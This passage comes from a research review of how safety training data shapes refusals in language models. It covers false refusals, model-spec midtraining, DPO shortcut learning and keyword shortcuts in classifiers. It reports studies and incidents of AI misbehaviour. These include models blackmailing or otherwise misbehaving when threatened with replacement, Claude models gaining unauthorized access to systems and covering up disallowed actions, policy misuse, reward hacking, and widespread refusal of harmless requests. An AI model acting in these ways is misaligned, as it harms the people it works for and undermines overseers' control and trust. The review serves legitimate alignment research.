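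The false refusal rates come from a search for stock phrases, which may miss refusals by the models trained on GPT-4o's reasoning, so the true improvement could be smaller. Nguyen and colleagues also tried a safety classifier on the Gemma models, but it could not be used to check these rates. It labelled none of the plain model's replies as refusals, because a refusal of a harmless request is safe text.

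Some of the benefit may come from writing out the reasoning before answering, as in the work on reflection. Nguyen and colleagues report that Gemma and Qwen consistently did this for both harmful and harmless questions. They don't report the same of Llama, whose false refusal rate fell by 17 points, compared with 35 for Gemma and 38 for Qwen. However, Kim and Kim's request-specific rationales reduced false refusals without any preliminary reasoning.

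Nguyen and colleagues also looked for the direction in each model's internal activations that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. In all three models, training with reasoning changed this direction differently than plain fine-tuning or a preference-based method did. This suggests that the reasoning affects how a model arrives at a refusal as well as how it words one, but it doesn't show that the model has stopped relying on keywords.

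The models trained with reasoning scored lower on 200 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Llama scored 35.5% after plain training and 31.5% with reasoning, a difference of eight questions that could easily be chance. Gemma's gap is less likely to be chance, because it scored 53% to 55% after plain training and 40% to 44% with reasoning, across several strengths of an intervention on its activations. Training with reasoning may have displaced some of the models' knowledge or made them worse at answering in the expected format.

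The chains of reasoning were attached to ordinary instructions as well as harmful ones, so this experiment doesn't show what would happen if only the safety responses changed. Nguyen and colleagues also acknowledge that they could not control the length and style of GPT-4o's reasoning.

### What demonstrations leave open

The same set of correct responses can fit several rules. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) argue in *Model Spec Midtraining* that this is why alignment training can fail in new situations. To teach the intended rule first, they propose training a model on synthetic documents about its model spec (a description of how it should behave, like Claude's constitution) before fine-tuning it on conversations that follow the spec.

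In a small demonstration, two copies of Llama-3.1-8B were fine-tuned on the same conversations about cheese, in which the assistant says, for example, that it prefers cream cheese to Brie. Before this, one copy was trained on documents that attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. After fine-tuning, the first copy also preferred affordable art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics. Models trained on the documents but not the cheese conversations adopted the values less strongly.

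The target responses were identical for both copies, so no measure of their diversity could predict which value each copy would learn. Reasons can therefore guide generalization even when they appear outside the targets. This suggests that in safety training, developers may not need a tailored rationale in every refusal if the model has already learned why it should refuse.

Li and colleagues found the same benefit in a more realistic test, where a model working as a company's email agent finds evidence that it may be replaced. Their spec explained why fear of termination can distort judgment and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning data contained only short conversations, with no tools and no threat of replacement. With both stages of training, misconduct fell from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. With only fine-tuning on responses that included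 written reasoning, misconduct was 48% and 14%, respectively.

That advantage may shrink with enough data. Qwen3 caught up when the researchers trained it on more responses with reasoning, increasing the fine-tuning set from 1,250 examples towards 80,000, and misconduct was then close to zero either way. Reasons in the documents and reasons in the targets may be partly interchangeable.

Another experiment controls for differences in length, which weaken most comparisons of reasons with bare refusals. Li and colleagues wrote three specs around the same five rules. One had only the rules, another added the reasons for each rule, and the third added detailed subrules until it was as long as the version with reasons. They used equal amounts of training text for each spec.

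Adding subrules and adding reasons both reduced misconduct overall, so some of the benefit came from spelling out the rules in more detail. Reasons had a clearer advantage against "policy misuse", where a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify a harmful action. In Qwen2.5, this occurred in 20% of cases with the rules alone, 12% with subrules and 2% with reasons. In Qwen3, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%.

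### Documents, stories and the risk of recitation

Kutasov and colleagues also trained base models on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. With a large set of both, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, though the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. Adding about 12,000 stories that showed psychological skills, such as setting boundaries and handling self-criticism, reduced misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3 compared with the earlier documents alone. The researchers aren't sure that these skills matter, because any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked.

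To produce varied documents, Claude first listed about a hundred document types, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts. It then split these into thousands of subtypes and wrote several documents for each. The instructions called for critical and neutral opinions as well as favourable ones, and banned overused names such as Chen and Sarah. This method varies content as well as wording. The researchers believe the variety of formats helped, but they did not test its effect separately from that of document quality.

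One experiment compared training on documents with training on the same content as questions and answers, where a user asked a question and the answer lightly rephrased the document. Documents taught the facts of the constitution better and led to fewer invented details. This fits the finding by Slocum and colleagues that documents implant facts more strongly than assistant replies do. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that question-and-answer training may also teach a model that the assistant makes things up when asked about itself. The two formats differed less on open-ended questions about values.

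A model could learn to recite the constitution without following it. To check for this, the researchers compared models trained on different mixes of documents. Models that recalled more facts about the constitution also tended to blackmail less and give better answers to open-ended questions. The researchers conclude that the models had partly absorbed the content. But the models also differed in how much text they had trained on. More text could improve recall and behaviour separately, so the correlation is weak evidence that one leads to the other.

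Reinforcement learning, in which a model generates responses and learns from scores on them, improved factual recall without improving the open-ended scores. The models also answered "what do you think" differently from questions about what Claude thinks, and this difference remained even in Claude Opus 4.5.

The benefits of document training persisted through reinforcement learning, which is some evidence of retention. But the training tasks in that test were chosen to promote harmless behaviour. Fine-tuning on summaries or school mathematics, as in the retention experiments, would have been a harder test.

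### Varied tools and system prompts

Most of Kutasov and colleagues' reinforcement learning tasks for harmlessness consisted of a harmful request with a short system prompt or none. In one comparison, they kept the user's requests fixed but added descriptions of tools, which were never useful for the task, and wrote longer, more varied system prompts. Misconduct on the dilemma tests fell somewhat faster when training included these versions, an improvement they call small but significant.

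They present this as evidence for diversity, but two other explanations are possible. The dilemma tests involve tools, so adding tool descriptions made the training more like the tests. Some of the new system prompts also described a situation where helping with the harmful request would be acceptable, which made the tasks harder as well as more varied. Adding the same tools and system prompt to every task would help separate these effects from diversity.

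### Behaviour outside the tests

When *Teaching Claude Why* came out in May 2026, Anthropic had applied these methods to every production model from Claude Opus 4.5 onward. Opus 4.5 never misbehaved in the dilemma tests. Kutasov and colleagues warn that this result doesn't guarantee safety in other situations, and that they have no systematic evidence on how the methods work in larger models.

Later reports from the same company describe serious misconduct outside these tests. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. These reports cast some doubt on how far the advice dataset's success generalizes.

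Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security evaluations that deliberately ran them without their usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these incidents, which became public in the summer of 2026, to poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Motivated reasoning is a particular concern when training targets contain reasons, because a model that has learned to reason its way to a decision can also argue for the wrong one.

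## Preference training: when more varied sources make safety worse

Most of the experiments so far trained models to imitate one good response to each prompt. Preference training pairs the good response with a worse one, so the model learns from how the two differ. If they differ consistently in an irrelevant way, such as style, the model can learn that difference instead of learning to be safe. Adding responses from more sources can introduce such a difference.

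### How DPO learns from a pair

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, proposed DPO as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which usually trains a separate model to score responses. For a prompt $x$ with a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[s(y_w)-s(y_l)]\big),\qquad s(y)=\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_0(y\mid x)$$

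Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is a frozen copy from before training, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. The score $s(y)$ measures how much more or less likely the response $y$ has become during training. The constant $\beta$, often 0.1, controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the frozen copy.

Suppose the prompt is "How do I blow up a house?", the chosen response is a refusal, and the rejected response gives instructions. Both scores start at zero, so the loss is $-\log 0.5 = 0.69$. If training makes the refusal about 150 times as likely and the instructions about 1/150 as likely, the scores become about 5 and −5. Their difference is about 10, which multiplied by $\beta = 0.1$ gives 1, and the loss falls to 0.31.

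Small changes in each token's probability can reduce the loss much further, because log-probabilities add up over tokens. If each response has 100 tokens, making each token of the refusal 16% more likely and each token of the instructions correspondingly less likely brings the loss down to 0.05. A slight shift in style throughout a response can therefore lower the loss as effectively as a change in what the model will explain. If both responses open with the same words, those words cancel out of the formula and can't help the model tell the responses apart.

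Training also slows down as the model gets pairs right. Rafailov and colleagues show that each pair's gradient is scaled by a weight, which in this example falls from 0.5 to about 0.05 by the time the loss reaches 0.05. If a stylistic difference distinguishes the preferred response from the rejected one in every pair, learning it can therefore use up most of the training signal before the model learns anything about harm. The common feature has a similar effect in the theory of Hong and colleagues.

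### Responses from one model and from eleven

In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how the source of the responses affects safety. They fine-tuned six base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on a mixture of general and safety data, then trained them with DPO on the same 10,000 prompts from a public safety dataset, varying only the response pairs. In some conditions, a reward model scored the candidate responses, and the best and worst became the pair. In others, the source determined which response was chosen and which was rejected. For example, a response from GPT-4o was always the chosen one and the model's own response always the rejected one.

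The table shows the percentage of 100 AdvBench requests that received the most harmful score from a GPT-4o judge, so lower is safer. The averages in the last column are calculated from the published results.

| Chosen and rejected responses | Llama-2 | Llama-3.1 | Mistral v0.1 | Mistral v0.3 | Qwen2 | Qwen2.5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-chosen against own | 51 | 64 | 31 | 56 | 69 | 68 | 57 |
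| Larger models against own | 47 | 50 | 33 | 62 | 69 | 68 | 55 |
| GPT-4o against own | 53 | 56 | 30 | 52 | 66 | 66 | 54 |
| Best and worst from six peers | 39 | 26 | 3 | 17 | 45 | 40 | 28 |
| Original human-labelled pairs | 22 | 27 | 4 | 25 | 35 | 41 | 26 |
| Best and worst from all eleven models | 25 | 30 | 4 | 5 | 30 | 39 | 22 |
| Best and worst of the model's own | 10 | 16 | 1 | 3 | 27 | 29 | 14 |

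Training on each model's own responses gave the safest result for all six models, though for three of them it beat the next best method by only two or three requests out of 100. The pattern was similar with prompts from a second safety dataset. The researchers don't report scores from before DPO, so it isn't clear whether the worst methods made the models less safe or only failed to make them safer.

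The number of sources can't explain the ranking. The pool of eleven models did better on average than the pool of six, and both did far better than the three methods in which the source determined the label. One of those three, which paired GPT-4o's responses with the model's own, used only two sources.

The results also depend on the scoring method. When Wang and colleagues searched for stock refusal phrases instead of using a judge, the eleven-model pool looked safest, with an average of 36% compared with 54% for the model's own responses. The search probably missed many refusals. For example, one model trained on its own responses declined a request without apologizing, by calling it "not appropriate for this platform".

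Wang and colleagues describe the problem as specific to safety. When they trained the models on general preference data instead, average scores on five standard benchmarks differed by at most two percentage points between methods. Some individual benchmark scores differed more. With GPT-4o's responses as the chosen ones, Mistral v0.3 scored 37% on MMLU, compared with 47% with the original pairs, but a higher score on a truthfulness test offset this in the average. These benchmarks also measure knowledge and reasoning more than the quality of written answers, where a preference for the wrong style would be easier to see.

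### Signs of a shortcut

The training loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps when GPT-4o wrote the chosen responses and the model being trained wrote the rejected ones, but it fell slowly when the model wrote both. Wang and colleagues interpret the fast fall as reward hacking, in which the model satisfied the training objective through superficial features.

They then trained a linear classifier, a very simple model, to tell chosen responses from rejected ones. It separated the GPT-4o pairs almost perfectly, but its scores for chosen and rejected responses overlapped on the self-generated pairs. Across the six models and all the methods of building pairs, the models were safest when the responses were moderately easy to separate. The researchers suggest that models learn style from very easy pairs, and that very hard pairs contain too little information about safety.

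Neither test shows what the models learned. Refusals and harmful instructions use different words, so a classifier should separate them easily even if they come from the same source and the model learns the right lesson. A model could also reach a low loss whether or not it learned the right lesson.

Tests of particular features didn't identify the cause either. After training on pairs that compared human-chosen responses with the model's own, the model responded harmfully to 51% of requests. The rate was 49% when the researchers matched the average length of the two sides, 60% when they removed leftover formatting marks, and 53% when they matched relevance to the prompt. They made these changes one at a time, so the model could still have used the remaining differences.

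### Variety that marks the label

An invented example shows why the same variety can be harmful or harmless. Each dataset below has one pair for a prompt about blowing up a house and one for a prompt about forging banknotes.

| Dataset | Prompt | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One style | House | Can't help with that, sorry. | Sure, here's how. |
| | Banknotes | Can't help with that, sorry. | Sure, here's how. |
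| Style marks the label | House | I must decline to assist. | Sure, here's how. |
| | Banknotes | I must decline to assist. | Sure, here's how. |
| Style balanced | House | I must decline to assist. | Sure, here's how. |
| | Banknotes | Can't help with that, sorry. | Certainly. The procedure is as follows. |

The second and third datasets each contain two formal and two casual responses, so counting styles over the whole dataset would not distinguish them. In the second, "prefer the formal response" gets every pair right, and so does "prefer the refusal". In the third, preferring the formal response is right only half the time, so the model has to learn to prefer refusals. The effect of variety therefore depends on whether it is spread equally over the chosen and rejected responses.

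*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) develops a theory of this using simplified models that score a response by a weighted sum of its features. At the first training step, the weight on each feature changes in proportion to its average difference between chosen and rejected responses. If formality is 1 for formal responses and 0 for casual ones, the average difference is 1 in the second dataset and 0 in the other two. Adding more pairs of the same kind doesn't help, because the average stays the same. A feature whose average difference is zero can also gain weight if it varies together with a feature that matters.

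These results are exact only for simple models and small changes. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* compared training data with 10% and 90% misleading correlations and found that the higher level often but not always made models worse.

Two rows of the results by Wang and colleagues come close to testing this idea on safety. The original human-labelled pairs and the "human-chosen against own" pairs share the same prompts and chosen responses, and differ only in the rejected responses. Replacing the original rejected responses with the model's own raised the average harmful rate from 26% to 57%, and by at least 27 points on every model. The quality or style of the chosen responses can't explain the increase. However, the replacements may have introduced wrong labels. The models had already had some safety training, so some of their own responses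 must have been refusals, and rejecting a refusal teaches a model to refuse less.

Uniform refusals can also reveal which response in a pair was chosen. If every chosen response is a stock apology and the rejected ones are varied, a model can rank every pair correctly by preferring apologies. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) uses the opposite contrast to make answers more varied. Each chosen text lists differently worded answers, and each rejected text repeats nearly the same answer.

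Developers already remove some of these differences. For example, the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes sampling four responses per prompt from the model itself, pairing the best with the worst, and discarding pairs in which one response is more than 1.5 times as long as the other.

Moya and colleagues propose adding "ties", pairs of equally good responses that differ in irrelevant features, and choosing the winner at random. For safety data, a tie could be two good refusals in different styles. In one test, they trained language models to choose between invented hotels by price, distance and rating, but irrelevant details such as lobby size also predicted the right choice in the training data. Ordinary DPO was 92% accurate on similar data but 64% accurate when the researchers reversed the irrelevant correlations. Adding ties kept accuracy at 92% on similar data and raised it to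 87% on the reversed data. Surface diversity helped here because it was deliberately unrelated to the label. *Selective Tie Learning*, a follow-up by Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), shows that a tie has no effect if the model already rates both responses equally. Using only ties where the model strongly prefers one response therefore achieves similar results with fewer ties.

### Is the model's own style the real advantage?

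Wang and colleagues suggest another explanation, that models learn safety best from text close to what they already write. This applies the argument for natural targets and self-distillation to preference pairs, although Zhang and colleagues found only a small benefit from drawing DPO pairs from the model itself.

The video company Bilibili reached the same view when it trained a small chat model. *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that human-written refusals had high perplexity under the model, and that using them as chosen responses made it refuse too often and forget other abilities. Using refusals the model wrote itself avoided this. But in the published example, the human-written refusal is a general apology, while the model's own explains what a computer virus does and suggests learning about protection. The refusals therefore differ in how specific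 they are as well as in who wrote them, and the report gives no figures for the comparison.

*CroCo* (2026) took both responses in each pair from another model, so the source couldn't indicate which one was preferred. A 9-billion-parameter multilingual model gained at most 1.7 points from training on these pairs, clearly less than from pairs of its own responses. This supports the style explanation, though the other model was smaller and may have written worse responses.

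*DCRM* (Huang and Goyal, 2025) compared more combinations, but on general chat rather than safety. It used the same 60,000 prompts throughout and measured how often a judge preferred the trained model's answers to GPT-4's, correcting for length.

| Source of the pairs | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 12.6% | 14.2% |
| Both from the model itself | 22.4% | 22.8% |
| Both from Gemma | 15.9% | 24.6% |
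| Both from Mistral | 15.5% | 19.4% |
| Gemma and Mistral, reward model picks | 14.1% | 20.0% |
| Gemma always chosen, Mistral rejected | 13.3% | 10.3% |

Llama-2 did much better with its own responses than with any others, as the style explanation predicts, but Llama-3.2 did slightly better with Gemma's. The last two rows use the same responses and differ only in their labels. When the labels always favored Gemma's response, Llama-3.2 ended up worse than before training. It also picked up irrelevant habits from the chosen responses, such as their heavier use of emojis. As in the safety experiment, part of the damage may come from wrong labels, since the reward model scored Mistral's response higher in roughly 30% of pairs. The result still casts doubt on the claim that the problem is specific to safety.

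A cleaner experiment would collect a safe and an unsafe response to each prompt from both the target model and another model, with a judge checking every label. Pairing each model's safe responses with each model's unsafe responses would give four sets of pairs, and comparing the results of training on each set would separate the explanations.

| Chosen (safe) | Rejected (unsafe) | If marking the label does the harm | If distance from the model's style does the harm |
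|---|---|---|---|
| Own | Own | Safe | Safe |
| Other | Other | Safe | Less safe |
| Other | Own | Less safe | Less safe |
| Own | Other | Less safe | Safe |

Wang and colleagues didn't test the last combination, which would be especially informative. Their results suggest that both explanations may be partly right. The human-labelled pairs, which resemble the second row, led to an average harmful rate of 26%. The rate was 14% for the model's own pairs and 57% when the human-chosen responses were set against the model's own. The gap between 14% and 26% could reflect style, or a reward model selecting better pairs than the human labels did. Style is a less likely cause of the gap between 26% and 57%, because the chosen responses were the same in both cases.

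Even if a model's own style helps, relying on it has limits. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) points out that DPO cannot directly make excellent responses more likely if the preference pairs contain none. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) finds that a model's own data and outside data complement each other, and that the model's own data helps mainly on tasks with a right answer, such as mathematics.

### More responses or more prompts for the same budget

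Before these studies, researchers had asked whether to spend a fixed labelling budget on more prompts or on more responses to each prompt. *Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways to allocate 48,000 labels. The researchers took a public dataset of helpful and harmless conversations with two responses per prompt and added responses from two other models. They trained small models either to imitate the best response or to learn the whole ranking. The table shows average scores from a reward model, where higher is better.

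| Prompts × responses | OPT-1.3B, ranking | LLaMA-7B, ranking | LLaMA-7B, best response only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24,000 × 2 | 53.8 | 55.2 | 54.6 |
| 16,000 × 3 | 54.7 | 55.9 | 55.5 |
| 12,000 × 4 | 55.3 | 57.5 | 56.1 |

More responses per prompt gave better results in every column, even though the models saw half as many prompts. The researchers argue that ranking more responses gives a clearer signal of what people prefer. But the gain was similar in the last column, where the model trained on only one response per prompt. Extra responses can help that model only by providing a better one to imitate, since the best of four is usually better than the best of two. Much of the benefit may therefore come from selecting better responses rather than from training on varied ones. The scores also combine helpfulness and harmlessness, so they don't show whether the models refused fewer harmless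 requests.

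## Evidence that the prompts cause the shortcut

Under a rival explanation, false refusals come only from the training prompts, in which alarming words always appear with harmful intent. If that were the whole cause, developers could fix the problem by adding harmless prompts that contain the same words, without changing their stock refusals.

### Keywords in safety classifiers

The cleanest support for this view comes from models that write no responses. A safety classifier screens prompts for a chat model and labels each one safe or harmful, so repetitive refusals can't have taught it a shortcut. Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, looked for keyword shortcuts in these classifiers. They scored how strongly each word $w$ in the training data goes with a label $y$:

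$$\text{LMI}(w,y)=p(w,y)\,\log\frac{p(y\mid w)}{p(y)}$$

Adding up the scores for all words and both labels gives the mutual information between words and labels. The factor $p(w,y)$ favours common words. Suppose half the text is in harmful prompts. A word that makes up 1% of the text and has 90% of its occurrences in harmful prompts scores 0.0076 bits, while a word a hundred times rarer that occurs only in harmful prompts scores 0.0001 bits. This may be why the words most associated with harm in the training data of WildGuard, an open classifier, include "write", "create" and "a". The five most associated with safety are "?", "I", "What", "How" and "can". In that data, safe prompts are usually questions and harmful ones are usually commands, so a shortcut can involve the form of a request as well as alarming words.

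Tasawong and colleagues then made meaningless prompts out of harm-associated words. WildGuard and another classifier, NemoGuard, generally rejected more of these prompts as the number of words grew, which did not happen with prompts made of random words. When safe-associated words were added to 683 harmful prompts, NemoGuard wrongly accepted as many as 135 of them, compared with about 40 implied by its usual accuracy on this test.

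Keywords can't explain everything these classifiers do. In XSTest, harmful and safe prompts contain similar proportions of the two kinds of keyword, yet WildGuard flagged 91.5% of the harmful prompts, and 98.4% of the prompts it flagged were harmful.

The researchers estimated the keywords' contribution by running the classifier on each prompt with its words shuffled, then subtracted that prediction from the prediction for the original. Full subtraction for harm-associated words raised average precision (the share of flagged prompts that are harmful) from 69.2% to 75.0%, but lowered recall (the share of harmful prompts flagged) from 93.6% to 86.3%, because the keywords had been producing correct answers as well as false alarms.

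The classifiers show that prompts can create a shortcut even without stock apologies in the targets. However, a two-way label is also the most uniform target possible. According to Hong and colleagues' theory, a network would learn more features from labels that named the kind of harm, so this evidence doesn't rule out that richer targets would help.

### Harmless phrases that trigger refusals

Xue and colleagues studied the same problem in chat models. They define a refusal trigger as what remains of a harmful training prompt after the harmful content is removed. They had GPT-4o list the harmless events in each prompt and rewrite the prompt around them. They kept a rewrite only if GPT-4o would answer it. For example, a request for steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a question about opening the cabinet and retrieving documents "legally and securely".

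They fine-tuned a version of Llama 3 that had little remaining tendency to refuse, weighting refusals at 0.2 in the loss and harmless examples at 0.8. The model's refusal rate on the triggers rose from 4% to 71%. The rate was also 71% on paraphrases that kept every detail, but 64% when the paraphrase could drop one detail and 45% when it could drop several. Because new wording alone made almost no difference, the model seems to have associated refusal with the situations described more than with particular words.

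The remedy was to use the triggers as harmless training examples. The table compares 248 trigger examples with about 22,000 ordinary Alpaca examples. The first three columns of figures show the percentage of harmless prompts the model refused, and the last shows the percentage of harmful HEx-PHI requests it didn't refuse. Koala contains ordinary conversation, and the OR-Bench prompts are a hard subset that resembles harmful requests.

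| Training | Harmless data | Koala | School mathematics | OR-Bench | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 5.0 | 0.0 | 16.8 | 84.6 |
| SFT | Alpaca | 57.2 | 95.8 | 99.9 | 0.0 |
| SFT | Triggers | 21.1 | 1.0 | 59.2 | 2.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | Alpaca | 6.7 | 0.0 | 98.5 | 0.3 |
| Reinforcement learning | Triggers | 4.4 | 0.0 | 57.1 | 9.7 |

The trigger-based examples greatly reduced false refusals while using about a ninetieth as much harmless data. Llama-2-7B-Chat wrote the training refusals for Qi and colleagues, so their openings were probably very uniform. The improvement therefore didn't depend on varied refusals. It was also incomplete. Xue and colleagues write that their method brought refusals below the starting level, but this happened in only two of twenty comparisons across all their models and training methods.

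A model that refuses 96% of school mathematics problems may have learned to refuse anything that doesn't look like Alpaca, which is a cruder rule than refusing prompts that contain alarming words. The triggers would prevent this because they have the same style and subjects as the harmful prompts, so intent is one of the few differences between them.

Another comparison is harder to interpret. When the harmless examples were rewrites that could drop one detail, refusals on Koala rose from 21% to 55%. Such a small edit shouldn't affect ordinary conversation so much, so the figures may vary a lot between training runs. The search for stock phrases may also have missed some refusals.

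The reinforcement learning results are particularly hard to explain by uniform targets, because this kind of training has no target text to imitate. With Alpaca as the harmless data, the model's refusal rate on OR-Bench prompts still rose from 17% to 98%. Uniform targets are evidently not necessary for false refusals, although the reward could have led the model to settle on a stock refusal by itself.

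### Training a model to tell similar prompts apart

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) traces false refusals to the kernel described by Ren and Sutherland, which measures how strongly training on one prompt affects the response to another. Lu, Xu and colleagues estimated this kernel for 25 harmful prompts, 25 harmless lookalikes and 25 ordinary prompts. It stayed high between harmful prompts and lookalikes throughout safety training, so learning to refuse "What's the process for terminating people I don't like?" would also raise the probability of refusing "What steps should I take to eliminate jobs at my company?"

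Their remedy is to add a stage called contrastive refinement before safety training. They give the model 500 harmful prompts and XSTest's 250 safe ones, without asking for a response. A loss at a middle layer pulls the internal representations of prompts in the same group together and pushes the two groups apart, while the later layers stay frozen. They then do ordinary safety training on 20,000 Alpaca examples and 1,000 harmful prompts with safe responses by GPT-4o.

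The table compares this with ordinary safety training alone and with adding the XSTest prompts to the fine-tuning data. It shows the share of harmless prompts answered and, in the last column, the share of responses to harmful prompts that a classifier judged safe.

| Model | Method | XSTest | OR-Bench | OKTest | Safe responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Ordinary | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
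| | Prompts added | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| | Contrastive stage | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| | Prompts added | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| | Contrastive stage | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Llama-3-8B | Ordinary | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| | Prompts added | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| | Contrastive stage | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

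The XSTest scores are weak evidence because both remedies used XSTest prompts in training. The gains on OR-Bench and OKTest are better evidence, and safety declined only slightly. Since the refusals were the same throughout, the setup is nearly the reverse of Kim and Kim's experiments. The models lost a little general ability. Llama lost the most, with its score on a science quiz falling from 0.45 to 0.39.

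However, the contrastive stage may have partly taught the models to distinguish styles of prompt rather than recognize intent. The harmful prompts came from people trying to provoke a chat model, while the safe ones were short, simple questions from XSTest. XSTest's unsafe prompts, which closely match its safe ones, would have been a stricter test.

Adding 250 harmless lookalikes also did surprisingly little, given how much 248 trigger-based examples did for Xue and colleagues. The proportions may explain the difference, since the lookalikes made up only about 1% of the harmless data in their study, while the trigger-based examples made up all of it in Xue and colleagues' study.

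López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, wanted Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation but answer factual questions about politics. For each harmful prompt, they generated a harmless one on the same subject. Adding about 5,000 of these to the training data reduced false refusals on 1,539 new harmless prompts of this kind from 32.9% to 4.2%. Refusals of the harmful counterparts fell less, from 91.9% to 87.7%. Some of the improvement could come from having more harmless data of any kind.

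In the same study, a model trained only on political refusals, with no harmless data, refused 74% of XSTest's safe prompts, up from 2% before training. Qwen had written nearly all of the training refusals itself, each in response to an individual prompt, so using separately written responses did not prevent a large rise in false refusals.

### Coverage of harm categories

Prompt variety can also mean covering more kinds of harm. Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested this by adding between 50 and 1,000 safety examples, from the same Bianchi and colleagues dataset that Kim and Kim used, to 20,000 Alpaca examples. They chose the safety examples at random, in equal numbers from each harm category, or in equal numbers from each category but only from refusals of harmful requests. A scoring model rated Llama-2-7B's responses to harmful prompts from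 0 (harmless) to 4.

| Selection | 50 examples | 150 examples | 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.16 | 1.48 | 0.57 |
| Balanced categories | 2.13 | 1.32 | 0.53 |
| Balanced categories, refusals only | 2.07 | 1.19 | 0.53 |

The score was 2.37 with no safety examples. Balancing the categories helped at 150 examples but made little difference at 50 or 1,000, so the number of examples mattered much more than their coverage of the categories. Choosing only refusals also helped at 150 examples, although it removes responses that give safe advice, which makes the targets more alike. The uncertainty ranges overlap for some of these comparisons.

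This experiment mostly concerns harmful output. The researchers found that false refusals rose as they added safety examples, but they did not isolate the effect of covering more kinds of harm. Broader coverage could in principle make false refusals worse, because it associates more subjects with refusal.

While sorting the dataset, Pham and colleagues also found refusals of harmless requests. In one example, the instruction is to research robbery laws in Kentucky, and the response is that robbery is illegal and the user should earn an honest living. A model trained on such examples would learn false refusals directly, without needing a shortcut.

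### Varied instructions or worked reasoning?

The closest thing to a direct comparison of prompts and targets comes from a dispute outside safety research. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama model on a card game and a navigation task. The card game requires the model to combine four cards into an arithmetic expression that equals 24. Under the rule stated in the prompt, the jack, queen and king always counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The navigation task used compass directions in training and relative directions such as "left" in the test.

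Both methods started from the same fine-tuned model. In the text versions, further SFT reduced success under the new card values from 11.5% to 3.4%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 15.0%. In navigation, the share of correct steps fell from 80.8% to 1.3% with SFT and rose to 91.8% with reinforcement learning. Chu and colleagues conclude that SFT tends to make models memorize their training data.

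In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) instead blame training instructions that never vary. They used the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Models trained with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right" failed completely when the prompt asked for numbers or letters. When the researchers kept the new prompts but scored the answers by the old instructions, success in Sokoban returned to 0.90 or more. The models could still solve the puzzles but had learned to ignore the instructions.

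Lin and colleagues tried two remedies, separately and together. One varied the instructions by assigning random words to the four moves or new values to the face cards. The other added step-by-step reasoning to the targets. Each cell gives the success rate for Qwen2.5-7B, then Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Instructions | Targets | Sokoban, letters as commands | Sokoban, larger grid and two boxes | Cards, face cards worth 5 | Cards, larger numbers |
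|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Answer only | 0 / 0 | 0.19 / 0.08 | 0.23 / 0 | 0.02 / 0.02 |
| Varied | Answer only | 0.92 / 0.89 | 0.09 / 0.12 | 0.71 / 0.64 | 0.03 / 0.04 |
| Fixed | Reasoning | 0.73 / 0.32 | 0.28 / 0.24 | 0.90 / 0.91 | 0.80 / 0.80 |
| Varied | Reasoning | 0.97 / 0.95 | 0.40 / 0.30 | 0.93 / 0.93 | 0.84 / 0.82 |

Lin and colleagues conclude that varied prompts fix the failure to follow new instructions and that reasoning helps with harder problems. The Sokoban results fit this conclusion fairly well. In the card game, however, models trained on fixed instructions with reasoning handled new card values better than models trained on varied instructions with only answers. Changing the targets can therefore overcome a shortcut that the prompts made possible.

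The prompts and targets are less separate than they appear in the table. When the instructions assign random words to the moves, the correct answer is one of those words, so the targets vary with the prompt. This prompt-grounded diversity could account for much of the benefit attributed to varied prompts. The reasoning targets are also much longer than the bare answers. The researchers chose the best checkpoint using the test results, which makes all the scores somewhat optimistic.

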